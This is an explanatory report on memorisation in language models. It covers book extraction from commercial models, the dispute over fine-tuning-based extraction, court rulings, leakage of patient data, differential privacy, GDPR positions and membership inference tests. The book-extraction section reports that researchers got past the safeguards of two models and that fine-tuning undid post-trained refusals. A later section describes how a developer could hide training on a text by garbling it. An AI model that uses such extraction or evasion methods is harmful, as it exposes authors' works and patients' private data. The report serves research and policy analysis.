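Hubble reveals such misses because Wei and colleagues know exactly what they inserted into the training data. The 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens gave clearly higher probabilities to Wikipedia passages that appeared four times than it would have if they had not been inserted. A test that required the model to reproduce the text exactly detected no memorisation at four copies and began to detect it only at 16.

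The direction of the question can matter too. The inserted chats paired usernames with people with particular jobs and hobbies. When the researchers gave the models a username and asked which of ten descriptions fitted, the models did little better than guessing. When they gave the models the description and asked for the username, the best result was 34 per cent, for chats that appeared 64 times. Someone who asked only the first question would have concluded that the model hadn't linked the two.

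Failure to find a memorised copy is weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data, because a text can appear in the corpus many times without any current test detecting it.

### Books from commercial models

Developers of commercial models train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and may also filter their output. Ahmed and colleagues tested how well this worked in August and September 2025 on four models that are now well behind the best: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They could see only the outputs, so they gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the continuation was close enough to the book, they kept asking for more. Then they measured how much of the book the model had reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches. They had to circumvent the safeguards of two of the models.

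| Model | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered | Safeguards circumvented |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

No control is needed to rule out chance, because no model could reproduce most of a 300-page novel just by being good at English. But the table can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorised, because the team used different settings for each one and didn't try to find the most that each could produce. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the end of the first chapter, so its 4.0 per cent may reflect its safeguards more than what is in its weights.

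*Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to recover. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised heavily. Most of these experiments recovered 10 per cent of the book or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of two of the eleven, and of two older, out-of-copyright books. The typical book is therefore much harder to recover than the best-known examples suggest, even among books that seem promising.

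Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the problem on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. When the 90 days ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. A company that deploys a closed model depends on its supplier to fix such weaknesses, and usually can't tell which texts the safeguards are blocking.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

In March 2026, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger claim, that three fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data, with single stretches of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small dataset. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand a plot summary into a full passage in an author's style, then gave them summaries of passages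 from the other books. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to make the models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

If this is right, safeguards against reciting books can fail when a customer adapts a model for an ordinary purpose, such as writing assistance. But the figure of 85 to 90 per cent depends on how the researchers counted. They divided each book into passages of 300 to 500 words and generated 100 versions of each passage. They counted a word in the book as covered if it was part of a run of five or more words that also appeared in at least one version. They excluded runs of five words that were already in the summary.

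In September 2026, A. Feder Cooper, who also worked on the matched comparison and the study of commercial models, published a detailed criticism, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper (2026) accepts that the long stretches are genuine extraction and finds it plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorised text, but he objects to the headline figure.

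A five-word match is far shorter than the usual 37 words, and a phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear in almost any novel. With 100 versions of every passage, such phrases have many chances to match. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, reported coverage was 20 to 51 per cent even though no single version had a matching stretch of more than 20 words.

Cooper also argues that the summaries may leak the text. GPT-4o wrote them at about half the length of the originals, kept the events in order and often reused the author's words. In Cooper's invented example, a book contains "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. A capable model could reconstruct the sentence from the summary, and the measure would count all eight words as memorised.

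Liu and colleagues did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended, which would have tested for both problems. They did fine-tune the models on machine-written stories instead of real novels, and described the result as almost no extraction. Cooper points out that GPT-4o still scored 19.4 per cent on *The Handmaid's Tale* after this, up from 6.3 per cent before any fine-tuning. The longest matching stretch stayed at 18 words, so although the score tripled, there was no sign that the model was reciting longer pieces of the book.

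He also doubts that anyone would use the method instead of buying a book. A person would need the book to write the summaries, and then to find the matching fragments in the output and put them in order. He estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500.

The closest thing to a reply is a revised version of the paper, which doesn't mention Cooper but adds figures on several of the points he raised. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one author and tested it on others, average coverage was 48.5 per cent. Runs of five to nine words accounted for 76.6 per cent of the covered text, and runs of at least 50 words for 5.6 per cent. Multiplying 48.5 per cent by 5.6 per cent suggests that these long runs covered only about 3 per cent of the average book. They covered far more of a few books, including 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* with GPT-4o.

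Liu and colleagues also estimated how high the score could go by chance. Comparing two unrelated books gave an average of 0.9 per cent, and comparing one book with the models' versions of another gave 11.1 per cent. Both are well below 48.5 per cent, so chance matches can't explain most of the coverage. This test doesn't address Cooper's second objection, because a summary of the wrong book can't leak the right book's text. They did find almost no correlation between a summary's overlap with its passage and the longest match the model produced. This is some evidence against leakage, though it is weaker for the short matches that make up most of the score. The revised version still has no test on books that the models could not have seen.

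There is strong evidence that these models had memorised long parts of some books and that fine-tuning led the models to reproduce them, but much weaker evidence that a book with 85 per cent coverage is 85 per cent memorised.

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published both before and after post-training. The earlier version reproduced up to 2,680 consecutive words of a book and reached a coverage score of 92. The post-trained assistant scored between 10.5 and 24.5, but after they fine-tuned it on Murakami, its scores rose to between 49.7 and 80.3. These scores have the same weaknesses as the others, but chance could not explain a run of 2,680 words. Post-training seems to have hidden much of the memorised text without removing it, so a deployer who finds no recited books in an assistant and then fine-tunes it would need to test it again.

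The researchers also used the long stretches to look for clues about training data that the developers haven't published. They searched for the longest ones from each book in two open web collections totalling more than 8 trillion tokens. An exact search failed to find about 90 per cent of those over 150 words. When the search ignored capitals and punctuation, only about 13 per cent were missing, so many of these passages were on the web in slightly altered form. Liu and colleagues think it likely that some of the models trained on complete pirated copies, because 80 of the 81 books are in the pirate collections Books3 or Library Genesis, but they call this evidence circumstantial.

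### Memorised copies in court

Courts have disagreed about whether a memorised text in a model's weights is legally a copy. On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German society that manages music authors' rights, in a case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The court held that memorising the lyrics in the model was an act of reproduction, and that the German exception for text and data mining didn't cover it, as Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, simple requests for the words of a named song produced nearly identical text, and the judges thought the matching text was too long and complex to be a coincidence. They also held that storing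 a work as numerical probabilities could count as copying it. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the case was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). By then the lower court had made a similar finding against the music generator Suno, and that judgment is also open to appeal. The High Court of England and Wales, by contrast, found in November 2025 that the image model Stable Diffusion did not store its training data, according to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*. In the United States, judges treated training on books as fair use in cases against Anthropic and Meta, but Ahmed and colleagues note that the writers who sued had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works.

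## Personal information held in a model

A chatbot can do far more damage by revealing a stranger's HIV status than by reproducing a novel, which may cost the author some sales. The disclosure can take a single sentence, and the usual 50-token extraction test could miss a sentence that short.

A model harms a person's privacy when it discloses a fact about them in a setting where the fact doesn't belong. A nurse who reads in a patient's notes that the patient had an abortion is doing her job, but the patient's employer should not be able to learn this from a chatbot. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) draws on this idea of context, which goes back to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It adds that the risk depends on what kind of information the model discloses and whether anyone can link it to a particular person.

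### Remembering, inferring and inventing

A model may reveal a fact because it memorised a record containing that fact, so it matters whether the record was in the training data.

A model may also infer a trait that no document stated. Given a man's age, job and medicines, it might infer that he has depression. Deleting every document about him from the training data would hardly change this inference, because the clues came from the prompt and the model learned how they relate to depression from texts about other people.

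Finally, a model may invent false information about a person. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a response to an official consultation, the German law professor Pesch (2025) argues that the legal debate has neglected this problem. Models can invent things even about people who appear nowhere in their training data, and she notes that nobody has a reliable way to detect such inventions. Knowing the training data doesn't prevent them, but it can help explain a false statement, because the model may have copied it from a web page that was wrong.

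### How much of the leakage is guesswork

An output alone rarely shows whether the model remembered a fact or guessed it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tried to distinguish the two using email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. They chose three multilingual models with public training data, so they could take real examples from it. When they gave the largest model, mGPT3-13B, the text that came just before each address or number, it correctly completed 527 email addresses (1.08 per cent of those tested) and 118 phone numbers (0.23 per cent).

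Clues in the prompt explain most of these successes. If a page mentions Maria Rossi and her company's website, anyone can make a good guess at her email address. Luo and colleagues measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.90 for the email addresses the model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. When they counted only addresses that scored below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two.

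The team also gave the model only a name or a few other details about the person. The model produced 172 correct email addresses, of which 143 were at Gmail, where many people use their first and last names.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies greatly overestimated the risk. Their filter probably discards some real memorisation, because a model may have memorised an address that resembles its owner's name, as Maria Rossi's does. But they also found that the probabilities rose with the hints in much the same way for addresses the model had never seen, which is better evidence that the models were guessing. The models are small and old by current standards, and the study didn't cover fine-tuning. A correct guess can also bring Maria Rossi as much unwanted mail as a remembered address, although removing her page from the corpus wouldn't have prevented the guess.

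### Models trained on patient notes

The risk is much greater when someone trains a model on private records. Ronaghi and colleagues continued the pretraining of Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors. They left the names in and trained the model on the full set of notes three times. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, including HIV, abortion and depression.

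They then asked the model to write notes about particular patients, varying how much the person asking already knew. For each diagnosis, they compared 200 patients from the training data with 200 others, matched on age, sex and number of notes. Half of each group was meant to have the diagnosis. The score below is the chance that the output points to the diagnosis more strongly for a patient who has it than for one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

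| What the person asking knows | Average score for patients in the training data | Lead over matched patients outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| The same, plus the name | 0.568 | 0.020 |
| The same, plus the name and some medicines | 0.593 | 0.024 |
| Name, date of birth and details of the latest appointment | 0.739 | 0.223 |

In the first three rows, the model did about as well on patients who weren't in its training data as on those who were, so what little it got right came from inference. In the last row, most of its success came from memorisation. An appointment reminder contains all the details in that row, so a relative or a billing clerk might well have them. The score was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

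When the model had the appointment details and wrote that a patient had HIV, it was right every time. However, nearly half of the patients in that test had HIV, compared with about 1 per cent in the training data, so false alarms could be more common in ordinary use. The scores also cover only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis.

With the appointment details, 95.9 per cent of the outputs contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's own notes. But 36 per cent of the copied tokens belonged to standard phrases, such as a list of symptoms the patient didn't have, so a count of copied text would exaggerate the harm. The researchers tested the model without post-training. Post-training might have made it recite less, or made it more willing to answer intrusive questions.

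A model can also learn names that it doesn't need for its task. For *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, to write follow-up plans from 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. Given the text before a name and the name's first letter, the original model completed 25 names correctly, and the fine-tuned model completed an average of 45.6 over several training runs. Both produced only about 15 different names, though, and the original model had presumably never seen these private records, so fine-tuning may mostly have made the model repeat names it could already guess.

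In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Li, Qian and colleagues report a larger leak from Llama 3 8B, which they fine-tuned to diagnose patients using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The model reproduced 3,192 identifiers from these records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. This total doesn't separate memorised identifiers from correct guesses, and ages are fairly easy to guess.

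Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues followed a related model through training and found that memorisation had already risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the records, while accuracy on new patients kept improving until the seventh.

### Removing duplicates and identifiers

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing repeated text before training. The Hubble experiments showed that fewer copies lead to less memorisation, but this does not limit what a model can learn from a single copy.

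Medical notes are hard to deduplicate because doctors often copy text from one visit's note into the next. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5 per cent of the memorised passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. A program that removed only identical notes would leave these passages in. Repetition also only partly explains memorisation. In the Munich data, the number of times a name appeared accounted for less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often the model produced it.

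Developers can also remove names, dates and other identifiers. Li and colleagues checked 200 of their model's outputs by hand and found 30 identifiers that an automatic tool had missed, 23 of which were only the patient's sex. More worryingly, they found 98 sensitive details that the standard lists of identifiers don't cover, such as a history of drug use. A neighbour might recognise a patient from a job, a village and a family tragedy even without the name.

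### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It requires that adding or removing one record should make little difference to the model that training produces. Formally, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

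The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε and δ are both 0, the record makes no difference. If ε is 2, any outcome is at most e^2, or about 7.4, times as likely with the record as without it. δ is a small allowance added to this limit.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain record was in the training data. With an ε of 2 and a negligible δ, nothing the attacker learns from the model can justify raising this above 88 per cent, because odds of 1 to 1 can become at most 7.4 to 1. An attacker who started at 1 per cent could justify no more than about 7 per cent.

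To achieve this, the training software calculates how each example would change the weights and caps the size of that change. It then sums the changes from a large batch of examples and adds random noise. The cap prevents any single example from changing the weights much, and the noise obscures the change it does make.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-weight model that Google trained with differential privacy from the beginning. The privacy guarantee has an ε of 2 and a δ of about 1 in 10 billion. The team ran the standard 50-token extraction test on roughly a million training samples and detected no memorisation, even when they counted near matches. Every earlier Gemma model had shown some memorisation.

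The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. Under the standard rule for groups of records, seven copies raise ε from 2 to 14. Since e^14 is about 1.2 million, the guarantee is then almost meaningless. It is also weak for someone whose address appears on hundreds of different pages. Differential privacy doesn't prevent a model from inferring or inventing personal information, because the model can still learn general patterns.

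It also costs a lot in performance:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues compare the result to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may be due to VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 recipe. Even so, few deployers in late 2026 would accept a model this weak.

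A hospital could instead apply differential privacy only while fine-tuning on its own notes. This protects the notes but not the people in the pretraining data, and Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" creates a false sense of security. When Szep and colleagues tried this on the small Munich model, correct completions fell from 45.6 to 27.3, close to the original model's 25, while the quality score fell only from 0.719 to 0.701. With an 8-billion-weight model, differential privacy made no difference in the one run they reported (50 correct completions against 48). Training that model to prefer text with the names masked left only three correct completions.

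### Filters and unlearning

An output filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it. It can easily block anything that looks like a phone number or a name on a list, but it can't detect every sentence that implies a diagnosis or check whether a sentence about a stranger is true. The memorised information also stays in the weights, so a filter doesn't help if someone obtains an unfiltered copy of the model.

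Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces certain information. Szep and colleagues tested a method that lowers the probabilities of chosen names. It cut correct completions from 45.6 to 29.0 on average. But when they counted a completion as correct if it matched any name in the records, the average rose slightly, from 9,835 to 10,066. They tested the model on different names from the ones they unlearned, so the experiment measures how well the effect spreads to other names, not whether a hospital could honour one patient's request for deletion.

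Pesch also warns that removing one person's data can make the remaining data easier to extract. She suggests that a filter may sometimes protect people better.

| Protection | What it guarantees | Can a deployer without the training data apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Nothing about any particular record | No |
| Removing identifiers | Only that the identifiers it found are gone | Only to its own fine-tuning data |
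| Differential privacy in pretraining | A limit on the influence of each training record | No, but it can choose a model trained this way |
| Differential privacy in fine-tuning | The same limit, for the fine-tuning data only | Yes, if it can control the fine-tuning |
| Output filter | Only that it blocks what it recognises | Yes |
| Unlearning, as tested in Munich | Nothing | Only for text it can specify, and with access to the weights |

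### Does a model contain personal data?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights contain such information, a company needs a legal basis just to hold them, and people may have the right to demand deletion.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that a model's weights never contain personal data. It says a model doesn't store the name "Mia Müller", only fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and numbers describing how fragments relate to one another. The authority contrasts these with an IP address, which points to a particular device and its user. It accepts that attackers have extracted personal details from some fine-tuned models, but it doesn't consider such attacks a reasonable way of identifying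 people, because they take too much work and may be illegal.

The argument about fragments would also imply that a diary contains no personal information, since its individual letters mean nothing on their own. The Munich court that ruled on song lyrics rejected similar reasoning under copyright law. The argument about effort is better, and Luo and colleagues' results partly support it for pretrained models. It fails for a model like the one trained on American patient notes, where an appointment reminder was enough to retrieve personal information.

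In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, rejected Hamburg's general rule. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that person's data from the model or that a query could produce it, even by accident. Regulators must consider every method of obtaining the data that people are reasonably likely to use, so they may demand stronger evidence for a public model than for one that only employees can access.

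*Language models with and without personal data*, by the law firm VISCHER, argues that a model contains personal data only if the people who actually use it are reasonably likely to extract such data. On this view, the same model could contain personal data when one company uses it but not when another does. By contrast, *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) treats models themselves as personal data, because the facts they store include facts about people.

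The Hamburg authority may since have changed its view. Pesch reports second-hand, citing two independent sources, that it explicitly gave up its earlier position at a Cologne court hearing on Meta's AI training. She thinks that public general-purpose models do contain personal data, because researchers keep extracting it. German regulators evidently saw the matter as unsettled in 2025, when the federal authority ran its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*.

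### When the developer may have broken the law

If a company deploys a model and later learns that the developer trained the model on some personal data it had no right to use, Hamburg holds that only the developer is responsible for the violation and the company can keep using the model. The EDPB accepts this result only if the model is anonymous, and a developer's claim of anonymity isn't enough to establish that.

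If the model isn't anonymous, the EDPB expects the deployer to make an appropriate assessment before using it. The deployer should ask where the personal data came from, whether any came from a data breach, and whether a court or regulator has found that the developer broke the law. This check should be more thorough the more the use endangers the people in the data. For some high-risk systems, the provider must declare that the system complies with data protection law. The EDPB says regulators may take this declaration into account but needn't treat it as proof.

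The deployer should also check for filters or access limits that reduce the risk to those people. A regulator can order a developer to erase a dataset or even a whole model, so a hospital that relies on a model should identify a possible replacement.

A deployer can do much of this with a description of the data and a search for past rulings, without seeing the files. But Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* warns that checking whether training complied with the GDPR would take considerable effort. If a developer won't name its sources, the deployer can record that it asked but can't confirm that the training was lawful.

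### A hospital's choice

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters. Model A is a commercial model with undisclosed training data. Model B is an open-weight model that the hospital would fine-tune on the notes of 20,000 patients. Its pretraining data is also undisclosed.

The hospital can measure the risk that model B will reveal those patients' diagnoses. It keeps the notes of another 1,000 patients out of the training data and matches them with 1,000 similar patients whose notes it used. It then gives model B each patient's appointment details and counts how often the model correctly states a sensitive diagnosis. Suppose the model does so for 120 of the patients in the training data and 40 of the others. The model can then infer about 40 diagnoses per 1,000 patients without having seen their notes, so memorisation accounts for about 80 per 1,000. Across all 20,000 patients,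 that would be about 1,600 people, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 1,130 to 2,070. The hospital can also count the wrong diagnoses to measure how often the model invents them.

The hospital can't do this for strangers in the pretraining data of either model. If model A writes that a named woman in another city has HIV, the hospital has no record to check, and can't tell whether the model memorised this, inferred it or made it up. Fine-tuning model B wouldn't remove the problem. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an earlier medical model, it kept most of the passages it had already memorised.

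Model B therefore has two risks, only one of which the hospital can measure. If model A writes good enough letters, the hospital could use it and put the relevant patient's notes in the prompt, which would keep them out of the weights. Model B might still be more accurate. At Yale, the model's first diagnosis was correct in 48.6 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and 54.8 per cent after. If the hospital wanted a similar gain, it could fine-tune with differential privacy, repeat the test and restrict the model to staff who are already allowed to read the notes.

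Information about the strangers would still be in the pretraining data, but a tool that drafts letters from one patient's notes is unlikely to output it. Pesch makes the same point about a transcription feature in a messaging app, which is far less likely to output personal training data than a public chatbot. The hospital can reduce the risk further by having a doctor check that each letter contains only facts from that patient's notes.

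## Testing whether a particular text was used in training

The woman in another city whom model A described as having HIV might want to know whether a page about her was in the model's training data, and a novelist might ask the same about a book. A membership inference test tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text is a member of its training data, meaning that the text was included in it. The test only has to detect the slight change that training on a text makes to the model, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the text.

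### What counts as the same text

Even someone who has the training data needs a rule for deciding whether a text is in it. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, imagines a writer called Paul, who goes to court and obtains a developer's 10 trillion tokens of training data. If Paul searched for his article word for word, he would miss a paraphrase, a Chinese translation or a copy with different capitals.

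Developers mostly look for runs of tokens or characters that a text shares with the training data. In the simplest version, a text counts as a member if at least one run of n tokens from it appears in the training data. A small n makes almost any text a member because of stock phrases, while a large n can miss a complete copy that has a few typing errors.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this definition by deleting text from a model's training data. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens and found 151,598 passages whose last 25 tokens it could produce word for word from the first 25. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40 per cent of them. When they instead deleted any stretch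 of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model could complete about 1 per cent.

The team searched the original data for a few of the surviving passages and found near copies of every one. Under the strictest filter, the passages that remained were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. So the models weren't generating complicated passages unlike anything in their training data, though an exact search would have classed many of those passages as absent.

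Liu and colleagues also showed that a developer could exploit the definition. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a *New York Times* article, and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. Some versions had random capitals, and others had tokens replaced with random ones at regular intervals. After fine-tuning on these, models could often complete the original text, even though no garbled version shared a long enough run with it to count as a match. A dishonest developer could therefore train on garbled versions of a text and truthfully report that a search found no copy.

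Membership tests also produce false positives. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag texts or images that only resemble something in the training data. A developer could demonstrate these errors in court to discredit the test.

The best definition depends on why someone is asking. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a lightly reworded text may keep sensitive information while no longer matching the original. A patient would want to count that text as a copy, while a novelist suing over copied sentences might care more about the wording.

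### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A membership inference test starts by scoring the text. The simplest score is the model's loss on the text, but a predictable text, such as a nursery rhyme, has a low loss even if the model never trained on that copy.

Min-K% tests whether a text was used in training by looking only at the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. The idea is that a text the model trained on should contain few very unlikely tokens. With K set to 20, the method averages the log-probabilities of the least likely fifth. Suppose a model gives every token in a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.4. In a second ten-token sentence, it gives eight tokens a probability of 0.7 and two a probability of 0.04. The average log-probabilities over all ten tokens are almost the same, at −0.92 and −0.93. Over only the two least likely tokens, the averages are −0.92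 and −3.22, so Min-K% rates the first sentence as more likely to have been in the training data.

Another approach is to compare the model with a reference model that didn't train on the text. Written so that a higher score suggests membership, the formula in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) becomes

score = loss under the reference model − loss under the tested model

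A nursery rhyme has a low loss under both the tested model and a reference model, so comparing the two losses largely cancels out its predictability. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) uses many reference models, some trained with the text and some without it. If the loss is usually about 2.1 with the text and 2.3 without it, a loss of 2.12 under the tested model suggests that the text was used in training. LiRA takes a lot of compute because it requires training all the reference models.

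The tester then sets a threshold, as in the matched comparison, using texts known to be absent from the training data. If 1 per cent of these texts score above the threshold, the false-positive rate is 1 per cent for texts of that kind. The true-positive rate is the share of texts from the training data that score above it.

Suppose a test catches 40 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and a publisher runs it on 100,000 articles.

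| Share of articles that are members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 | 500 | 98% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 950 | 68% |
| 0.2% | 80 | 998 | 7% |

The test is equally accurate in each row, but 93 per cent of its flags in the last row are false. A flag multiplies the odds of membership by 40, so the odds after a flag depend on the odds before it. Those starting odds are much higher for a novel in a pirated collection that the developer probably used than for a random web page. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the share of flags that were correct fell from nearly 100 per cent to much lower levels when members were realistically rare and the models generalised well.

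Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A test can have a fairly high AUC and still be useless for accusing anyone, because AUC is a poor measure of how many members the test catches when false alarms are rare.

### Why early tests seemed to work

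WikiMIA, a widely used test set, took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. A reader can tell the two groups apart by content as well as by date. For example, an article about a balloon over North America in February 2023 can't have been written in 2016.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers built a classifier that only counted words, without using a language model. On WikiMIA, it identified 94.7 per cent of the members (the articles labelled as training data) at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, far better than the best published membership test on the same articles. High scores on WikiMIA were therefore not evidence that a test could detect whether a text was used in training.

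Removing duplicates can cause a subtler version of the same fault. If researchers remove non-members that overlap with the training data but don't treat the members in the same way, the remaining non-members are unusually distinctive. For this reason, a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on some parts of a later test set.

Wang and colleagues avoided these differences by using copies of a model saved during training. Each copy had trained on the text used just before it was saved, but not on the text used just after. Because the developers had shuffled the data, both sets of text came from the same mixture. The researchers tried six published methods on five models from the open Pythia family, with up to 2.8 billion weights. None of the methods did significantly better than chance.

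### The best results on matched data

More recent experiments show that training does leave a faint but detectable trace. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights. It matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and text quality. A word-counting classifier did no better than chance at telling them apart. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68, and Min-K% reached 0.66. One of the best was also among the oldest and simplest. It compares a text's loss with how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the text.

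The average combines very different scores for different kinds of text. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than anything else, while the compression method scored only 0.59 on pretraining data. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, scores changed by as much as 0.42, more than the difference between guessing and the best result.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, investigated whether these tests are weak only because they use little compute. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass through a suitable amount of data. When they trained a small model with two passes through half the data,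 the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. They found no correlation between how easy a text was to detect and how easy it was to extract.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic experiment so far, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated Ai2's midtraining of OLMo 2 1B with the same 50 billion tokens in the same order, except for a small part that they replaced with new documents. They drew these from 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty, choosing one from each pair by coin flip. Ai2's own model was a nearly perfect reference because its training differed only in those replacements.

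For documents the model had seen once, training raised the probability of each token by about 2 per cent on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4 per cent of pairs. But the effect varied so much between documents that a test using Ai2's model for comparison, with an AUC of 0.767, identified only 3.8 per cent of the documents used in training at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If 0.2 per cent of the candidates had been used in training, fewer than one in a hundred of the documents it flagged would be correct identifications. A refined score raised the detection rate to 8.8 per cent. Tests without a reference model performed close to chance.

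Some texts are easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the basic comparison detected 52 per cent of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5 per cent of arXiv papers. The rate rose with repetition, to about 14 per cent for arXiv papers that appeared twice in the training data, 41 per cent for those that appeared four times and 79 per cent for those that appeared eight times, though each of these figures rests on only about 100 pairs. After post-training, 89 per cent of the average effect remained.

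In the same experiment, arXiv papers that were in neither model's training data became about 4 per cent more probable per token under the new model because it had trained on other arXiv papers. This increase was nearly twice the extra increase from training on a paper itself. Someone who compared the two models without matched papers could easily mistake the effect of training on other physics papers for evidence that the new model had trained on a particular physicist's work.

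### Can a test prove that a text was used?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that even a much better test couldn't prove that a commercial model trained on a given text. To accuse a developer fairly, an author needs to know the false-positive rate for that text:

false-positive rate = P(the test flags the text | the model trained without it)

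This probability concerns what would happen if the developer retrained the model many times without the text. Nobody outside the company can do that, and it would cost too much anyway. Testing the existing model on other texts does not measure this probability. Suppose half of all possible training runs without the suspect poem would still produce a model that predicted it very well, but no run would produce a model that predicted any other poem well. Tests on the other poems would then suggest a false-positive rate of zero, while the true rate for the suspect poem was 50 per cent.

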